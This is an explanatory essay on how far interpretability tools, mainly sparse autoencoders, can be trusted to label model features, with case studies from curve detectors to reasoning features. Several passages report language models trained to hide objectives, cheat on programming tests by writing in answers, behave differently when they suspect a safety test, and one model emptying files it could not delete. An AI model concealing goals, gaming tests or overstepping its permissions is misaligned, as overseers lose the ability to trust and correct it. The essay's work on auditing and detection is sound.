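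Compiled networks are unusually tidy. *InterpBench* (2024) uses them as patterns for 85 more realistic networks. Each is a transformer with more attention heads than the compiled version, trained so that swapping a value between two runs has the same effect as swapping the corresponding value in the program. The extra heads leave the network with parts that play no role in the program, which a method could mistakenly include. One more network follows a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers proposed for how GPT-2 chooses between names such as Mary and John.

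Researchers have mainly used these networks to test methods for finding circuits, the chains of components that carry out a task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that *InterpBench* isn't directly applicable to SAEs. A short program also has only a few quantities to label, whereas language models are often hard to label because they have thousands of similar features. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that a method's findings in a compiled network may not generalise to one that learned from data.

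### Board games

Researchers don't plant the features in a network trained on a board game, but they know many of the right answers. They train a language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a grid and turn over each other's discs. The network learns to predict the next move. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that it never receives the rules or the state of the board. But the moves and the rules determine where every disc lies at each step, so a researcher can calculate the position and compare it with the network's features. Tracking the position would help the network predict moves, because whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board.

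*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used Othello and chess networks to measure the quality of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The chess network was trained on 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time. If a feature is labelled "white knight on f3", a computer can check the label against every position in thousands of games. The score therefore doesn't depend on a judge with the same biases as the explainer, as it can when someone has to decide whether a passage is about cancellations.

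Even a correct record of the board can mislead, because the network may describe it in other terms. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that an Othello network doesn't encode a disc as black or white. It encodes the disc as "mine" or "yours", and the two swap with every turn. Someone who tested a "my disc on d3" feature against the label "black disc on d3" would get these results:

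| Whose turn | Disc on d3 | Feature | Label predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Black | fires | fires |
| Black | White | silent | silent |
| White | Black | silent | fires |
| White | White | fires | silent |

The label is right half the time, the same as chance, although the feature tracks the disc perfectly. As well as checking for a match, the researchers changed a square in the network's activations from one owner to the other, and the network began to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board.

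Such a network might also represent more than the position on the board. A feature that fires when a game is nearly over would match no single square, so a researcher who scored it only against the squares would wrongly count it as a failure of the SAE. Squares and discs are also much more definite than the concepts that matter most in a safety review, so a method that can find a knight on f3 may still be unable to tell guilt from awkwardness.

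### Finding a hidden objective

A test closer to real use starts with a working language model. Researchers train it further to behave in some unusual way and to hide that behaviour, then people who haven't been told what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran a test like this in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

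SAE features were only one of several techniques the teams used, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed. Nobody can replay the game with the same people once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator could always question the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It examined each model 16 times with each tool and ended every attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

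With questioning alone, 35.5 per cent of attempts succeeded. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model at all. It wrote many varied openings and let the model continue them as plain text, outside the usual format of a conversation. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help in some individual cases, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe one in which the model had learned to be sceptical of laws regulating AI:

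| Tool added to questioning | Successful attempts out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 14 |
| Many generated openings for the model's replies | 15 |
| Many generated openings as plain text | 15 |

Here the SAE found features labelled as relating to AI governance and criticism of government. These labels led the investigator to ask the model about AI policy, and the evidence came from the model's answers.

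A failed attempt doesn't always mean that the labels were bad. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the test answers. The SAE turned up a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The success rate measures the tool and its user together, so a better investigator might get more from the same labels. It also doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, because a vague or slightly wrong label could still lead to the right question.

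The advantage of examining a model's internals over questioning it depends on whether it answers truthfully. *Pando* (2026) trained 720 models to make decisions by known rules and varied whether they explained those rules truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every method that examined its internals. Internal methods would be most valuable when a model's explanations can't be trusted, and averaging results over honest and dishonest models would hide that advantage. But *Pando* also reports that most of the internal methods it tested failed.

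### Is planted structure easier to read?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted feature may be simpler than one that training produces, or stored differently. Language models with hidden behaviours provide direct evidence for this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after they were trained on a single narrow subject. The training left signs of that subject in the activations for the first few words of a text, even when the text was about something else. These traces are a side effect of the planting, and a behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might not leave any.

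In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily the quirk could be read from the activations. The quirk was often hardest to read when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data, the most realistic of the seven methods. It was generally much harder still to read in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. A high score in an auditing game may therefore depend as much on how the behaviour was planted as on the method that found it.

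Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that an easy case is still useful as a lower bound. SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few directions, and in *SynthSAEBench* this is true by construction. An SAE that fails there is unlikely to work in a real network, where the assumption may be only roughly right. But a success may only reflect how easy the case was. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly says that recovery on artificial data holds only for the process that generated the data.

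The reply also holds only if the artificial case is easier in every way that matters, which isn't always so. The SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* had room for only 4,096 of the 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this because real SAEs are probably too small as well, but nobody knows by how much. In *AuditBench*, the SAE came from an earlier public release for the original Llama model, so it had no chance to learn a feature for a behaviour that the researchers planted later. The SAE's poor results there are weaker evidence against SAEs than a failure on an easy case would be.

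Researchers can avoid planting if they find the right answer by experiment. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that models had picked up on their own. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misread a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names had been causing it.

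They collected many such cases and asked a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. It predicted once from the conversation alone and again with access to SAE features and their labels, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. All three had worked in earlier games with planted behaviours, so this is the most serious evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that were not planted.

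The tools' output improved some predictions but misled the predicting model about as often. It nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and what the researchers would change, but almost never described one as causing the other. A judge found an explicit causal statement in the autoencoder's descriptions for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. A label could accurately describe what a feature responds to without helping with this task. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed the tools only to read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Their result therefore doesn't count against ablation or patching.

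### What a good result is worth

A method's success on known cases is a reason to trust it on new ones, to the extent that the new cases resemble the known ones. Suppose a method labels 95 per cent of common features correctly and 15 per cent of rare ones, a gap in the same direction as the one Korznikov and colleagues found in recovery. In a test where nine features in ten are common, it would score 87 per cent. If a researcher then used it on a rare feature, such as one for a model's deception, the label would have a 15 per cent chance of being right. To make the test informative about that label, the researcher would have to plant features that were about as rare and as similar to one another, and report the results for those features separately.

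Even a well-matched test measures only how often a method is right. If a method correctly labels 99 of 100 known features, someone using it on a new network can expect about one wrong label in every hundred, but the test can't show which one. The success rate is a sensible initial estimate of how likely a label is to be correct before anyone has examined it. If feature 4,112, labelled "cancelled or postponed events", then fires on "The concert starts at eight", that is evidence against that label, however well the method did elsewhere.

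## Has any feature been deciphered by these standards?

Researchers have studied only a handful of features closely enough to grade. The best known are ten neurons in an image classifier, one SAE feature in a very small language model, and a set of directions in networks that only do addition. These cases all date from 2023 or earlier, and later work has changed what we can conclude from them. Researchers have done less testing on features that matter more for judging a current model, such as those labelled as reasoning or as awareness of being tested.

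The same five tests apply to each case: prediction on unseen cases, a null control, independent agreement, intervention, and fit with connected features.

### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. One of its early layers contains ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, wanted to convince sceptics that such neurons exist, and they divided the label into four claims:

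- Curves make the neurons fire, not something that merely tends to appear with curves.
- The neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- They have no second, unrelated meaning.
- Together they cover every orientation.

The first claim needed support because many of the photographs that most strongly activated one neuron, 3b:379, were of clocks, so an explainer who saw only those might have labelled it "clocks". The researchers therefore had a computer adjust an image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they rewarded the computer for finding varied images.

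Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images, covering both weak and strong firings, by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. Strong firings were nearly always on curves, but the neuron fires on about 11 per cent of image patches, mostly weakly. When the researchers weighted each firing by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the total firing strength.

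*Curve Detectors* attributes the remaining firings to noise and labelling errors. The researchers traced some of these firings back to the previous layer and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The explanation is plausible, though someone who expects a curve could find a faint one in many images.

Drawings gave clearer evidence, because the researchers could set the orientation and radius exactly. Some drawn curves produced responses 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average. As hard negatives, the researchers drew angles, two straight lines meeting at a corner. The neuron responded to these more weakly, and its response grew as they rounded the corner. "Curves at this orientation" is therefore a better label than "any shape at this orientation", although the boundary between curves and angles is gradual. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also cause large changes in the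 response, which someone relying on the label would not expect.

*Curve Circuits* (2021), by much the same team, explains how the network builds these neurons. Earlier layers detect short lines, and a curve neuron has positive weights on the line neurons that match the curve's direction at each point. For an arch, these neurons detect a rising line on the left, a level one in the middle and a falling one on the right. The team then wrote a small program that set about 50,000 weights according to this explanation, without copying the original weights. The resulting neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original neurons did, across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colour and texture less well.

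The hand-written version tests several labels at once. If the team had been wrong about what the line neurons detect, a curve detector built on that account would probably not have worked. Its success doesn't prove that every detail of the original works the same way, but the team had also read the main steps from the network's own weights. The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months.

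Later studies have supported the "curve detector" label but questioned whether individual neurons are the right unit to label. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same network. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. One neuron responded to two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature, which grew weaker as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty. Gorton offers these results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

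Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the neurons and the SAE features are both fragments of one continuous structure. They trained a relative of the SAE that groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks may be active, but not where the activation may lie within an active block. A single block responded to curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through an angle θ, the activation within the block follows a closed path:

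m(θ) = Σ (u_ω cos ωθ + v_ω sin ωθ)

u_ω and v_ω are fixed directions, and ω is a whole number that gives how many times that part of the path goes round in one full turn of the curve. The parts with ω equal to 1, 2 and 3 account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. The first part distinguishes all orientations. The second is the same for curves that point in opposite directions. For curves at 30 and 210 degrees, for example, cos θ is 0.87 and −0.87, but cos 2θ is 0.5 for both.

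Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of SAE features is an artefact of the method. This is reasonable for the SAE features, since one block could replace them, but less convincing for the neurons, which are parts of the network regardless of the method. "Curves at 30 degrees" can remain a correct label for a neuron even if a complete account of the layer would treat orientation as one continuous quantity.

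### A feature for Arabic script

When Bricken and colleagues set out criteria for a good feature in a language model, they cited the claims about causality, generality and purity in *Curve Detectors* as a template. They also required a feature's effects on the output to be consistent with what makes it fire. One feature they tested in detail fires on Arabic script. It came from a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features, trained on a one-layer transformer.

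Arabic script has the advantage that nobody needs a language model to judge whether a passage contains it. Some tokens are only fragments of characters, however, so the researchers scored each token by how much more common it is in Arabic script than in text generally:

log [ P(token | Arabic script) / P(token) ]

The specificity test measured the share of the feature's firings that were on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25 per cent for the weakest firings to 98 per cent for strong ones. Because the test used ordinary text, these figures account for the script's rarity, unlike scores from a balanced test.

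The label did less well on sensitivity, which is whether the feature fires whenever Arabic script appears. The correlation between the feature's activity and the presence of the script was 0.74. The feature did not fire on the common prefix *al-*, the Arabic for "the", but a different Arabic feature did. When the tokeniser split a character into several pieces, the feature fired only on the last one. "Arabic script" therefore describes most of what makes the feature fire but overstates how much of the script the feature responds to. Researchers later studied gaps of this kind as "absorption".

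The feature's effects matched the label. Its direction raised the model's predicted probabilities for Arabic tokens, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, the model wrote in Arabic script. A second network, trained from a different random seed, had a feature whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with this one's.

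A null control for the Arabic feature would be a search for a similar feature in an untrained network. An SAE could still find features for single Arabic tokens there, but nothing would cause it to group hundreds of them together, so the Arabic feature would probably pass. The earlier comparison with a random one-layer transformer compared average scores, so it can't show whether this one feature would pass.

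Even if the feature passed every test, its label would describe only a writing system, which is visible directly in the text. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is made of features or whether features are just a convenient way to describe it.

### Arithmetic on a clock

The most complete explanation of any learned features is for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock and worked out how it did so.

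The network places each number a on several circles at once. On each circle, the number sits at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is the number of times the 113 numbers wrap round the circle. The features are the two coordinates of this point, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network combines the features of the two inputs, a and b, in the way that a standard identity requires:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

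It then scores each possible answer c by adding up the results from all its circles:

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each term is 1 if c is the right answer. A single circle with k = 1 would barely separate neighbouring answers, since an answer one too high would score 0.998. The network the team studied in most detail used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

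Anyone allowed to use all 56 possible values of k could describe any network in terms of circles, even a random one, so such a description isn't impressive by itself. Fel and colleagues included a null baseline in their work on curves for the same reason. The evidence is that this network relies on only five circles. Removing those five ruined its answers, while removing the others did no harm. A random network would have spread its activity over all 56.

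The labels also constrain each other. The last step works only if the middle step produces the cosine of the sum, and the middle step works only if the first produces the right coordinates. The network has only 12,769 possible input pairs, so researchers can check the explanation on every one.

But the circles alone don't reveal the algorithm. Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that similar networks can use the same circles differently, by taking the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2. This fails for opposite numbers such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. The network needs other circles for such pairs.

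The two algorithms make different predictions. In the first, how clearly a circle points to the answer doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. In the second, the signal shrinks in proportion to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

This is 0.5 for 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock and zero for 9 and 3. Zhong and colleagues found that a network's design, including how far it could use attention, affected which algorithm it learned. Someone who found the circles in a new network and assumed it used the first algorithm could label every feature correctly and still misunderstand the computation.

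Larger models seem to contain related structure. Fel and colleagues cite several studies that found it in language models doing modular addition. But language models also do many other things, and a list of 12,769 inputs would not cover them.

### Features labelled as reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, which first circulated in 2025, looked for the features responsible in a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. They chose ten words that such models use much more often than ordinary worked solutions do. They then scored each of 65,536 SAE features by how much of its activity fell close to those words:

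score = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

Each share is the feature's average activity relative to that of all the features together. H lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when a feature is equally active around all ten words, so the formula penalises features that respond to just one of them. The researchers read passages that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 features, which they described as representing uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

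They then tried steering with these features. Of the 46, nine improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark called MATH-500 by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or reduced it slightly, and eight reduced it by up to 4 points. The researchers tested the best nine further, together with one that shortened the model's answers. These are some of the results:

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average length on AIME, in tokens |
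| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104, "uncertainty" | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The gains are modest evidence for the labels. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the largest gain is four extra correct answers and the other two gains are one each. Selection partly explains the MATH-500 results, because the researchers chose the features using the same benchmark. Galichin and colleagues suggest that amplifying the features prolongs the model's thinking and helps it answer correctly, but the feature with the largest gain made the answers slightly shorter.

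Their comparison with the base model, which had no reasoning training, is more persuasive. None of the 46 features appeared in an SAE for that model, and only 4 per cent appeared after the researchers retrained the SAE on text written by a reasoning model. When they used both the reasoning model and its text, 51 to 60 per cent appeared. If the features only detected words like "wait", many should have appeared when the base model read text full of such words. The researchers acknowledge that the method might have missed features whose directions had shifted.

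Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suspected that features selected in this general way track the vocabulary of reasoning. They explain why an SAE might favour vocabulary. Suppose an activation has one component of size 1 for a cue word and 100 components of size 0.1 for the reasoning itself, which people can phrase in many ways. The two parts have the same Euclidean norm. A common sparsity penalty shrinks every entry by a fixed amount, say 0.2, and sets anything smaller to zero. This reduces the cue word's component to 0.8 and sets all 100 reasoning components to zero.

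They tested this on six models in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they picked the 100 features that differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into the web text. In 45 to 90 per cent of cases, the feature's activity rose. They measured the rise by

d = (average with the words − average without) / spread

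and counted any significant rise with d of at least 0.2, which is a small effect. In the 14 combinations that the main results cover, 23 to 66 per cent of features showed a large effect, with d of at least 0.8.

Ma and colleagues then tested 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what pattern each feature detected, write text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and reword real reasoning while keeping its meaning. None of the 248 passed. Some fired strongly on openings such as "Let's break down" in text without reasoning, but barely fired on the reworded reasoning.

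A test that rejects every candidate needs a positive control, a feature with a well-established label that should pass. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions for each feature, and many sound labels have exceptions. The Arabic feature, for example, would fail if Gemini searched for Arabic text that doesn't activate it. Activations on text without reasoning are more damaging than such exceptions, because they show that a feature can be highly active when what its label names is absent.

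Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE for one of their six models, but selected candidate features by their own method. In that SAE, 59 to 77 per cent of the candidates responded to inserted words. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the 46 published features, but didn't test them directly. Ma and colleagues point out that it also doesn't rule out features that respond partly to reasoning and partly to its vocabulary, or reasoning spread over many features.

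The conference version of Galichin and colleagues' paper does not discuss these results. Other researchers disagree about the original work. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that, of the features selected by Galichin and colleagues' score, only 33 per cent could control a reasoning strategy in one model and 27 per cent in another. Choosing features by their effect on the output raised these figures to 61 and 52 per cent. Yet *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), published four months after Ma and colleagues' paper, still cites the original features as direct evidence of internal reasoning mechanisms.

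### A feature behind a safety judgement

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than it would in real use. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it looked for signs of this inside the model. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the company found that SAE features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", fired more often over the later stages of training. Anthropic then steered the model along these features.

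Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the effects of suppressing such representations in honeypots (scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave) and in longer simulated conversations. This intervention is more relevant than making a model talk about a bridge, because it measures the behaviour that the safety judgement is about. It does not establish what the feature represents, because a feature labelled "AI safety" could respond to that topic without representing a belief that a test is under way.

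Anthropic later ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, using directions taken from contrasting examples instead of SAE features. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the system card, reports that suppressing these directions made the model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The directions may represent awareness of a test, in which case the model had been refusing some requests partly because it suspected one. But they may instead represent caution about anything that looks like a safety issue, and suppressing that caution would also make misuse easier, even if the model never suspected a test.

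Evidence from natural language autoencoders has the same ambiguity. *Claude Knows When You're Testing It*, a newsletter article, reports that signs of unspoken test awareness appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations and in 16 to 26 per cent of transcripts from safety evaluations. These signs became less common when researchers rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. Both results fit "awareness of being tested" and Šekrst and Geld's rival reading, "this prompt looks artificial", equally well. Tests built from real conversations would help to distinguish between the two readings.

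Cue words may also explain why the feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired when Claude Mythos Preview emptied files it could not delete. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the same system card, notes that the feature fired on terms like "dishonest" while the model was proposing the workaround. The label may be right, but a feature that only detects words about wrongdoing would also have fired there. Ma and colleagues' two tests would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could insert "dishonest" into an innocent passage, such as a dictionary entry, and reword the model's plan without moral terms, then check whether the feature fires in each case.

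### The grades side by side

An empty cell means that none of the work described above ran a test of that kind on the feature.

| Features | Unseen cases | Null control | Independent agreement | Intervention | Connected features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curve neurons | Good on drawn curves, unclear for weak firings | | SAE features match, but a block method merges them | A hand-written version responds similarly | The neurons' inputs are lines that fit the curve |
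| Arabic script | 81% of firings correct, but some Arabic missed | | Close match in a second network | Removing and raising it both had the expected effect | Other Arabic features fire in some of the gaps |
| Clock arithmetic | Researchers can check every possible input | Five circles out of 56 are enough | Same circles, but sometimes a different algorithm | Only the five circles are needed | Each step supplies what the next one needs |
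| Reasoning | Similar features failed | None of the 46 found in the base model | | Small gains, and most features had little effect | |
| "AI safety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | | | Steered in tests of behaviour | |

The clock features, which belong to a network with a single task, come closest to a full decipherment. The labels for the Arabic feature and the curve neurons are good descriptions with known gaps, much as scholars can read most Maya inscriptions but not every glyph. The evidence is weakest for labels that attribute something like a mental state to a model, and a safety assessment is most likely to depend on those labels.

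The results for the reasoning features resemble those for the Isthmian script, where the people who proposed a reading found support for it and sceptics found that it failed. Galichin and colleagues tested different features from Ma and colleagues and used different methods, so both groups could be right about what they measured. The most direct check would be to run the cue-word and rewording tests on the original 46 features, alongside some features whose labels nobody disputes.
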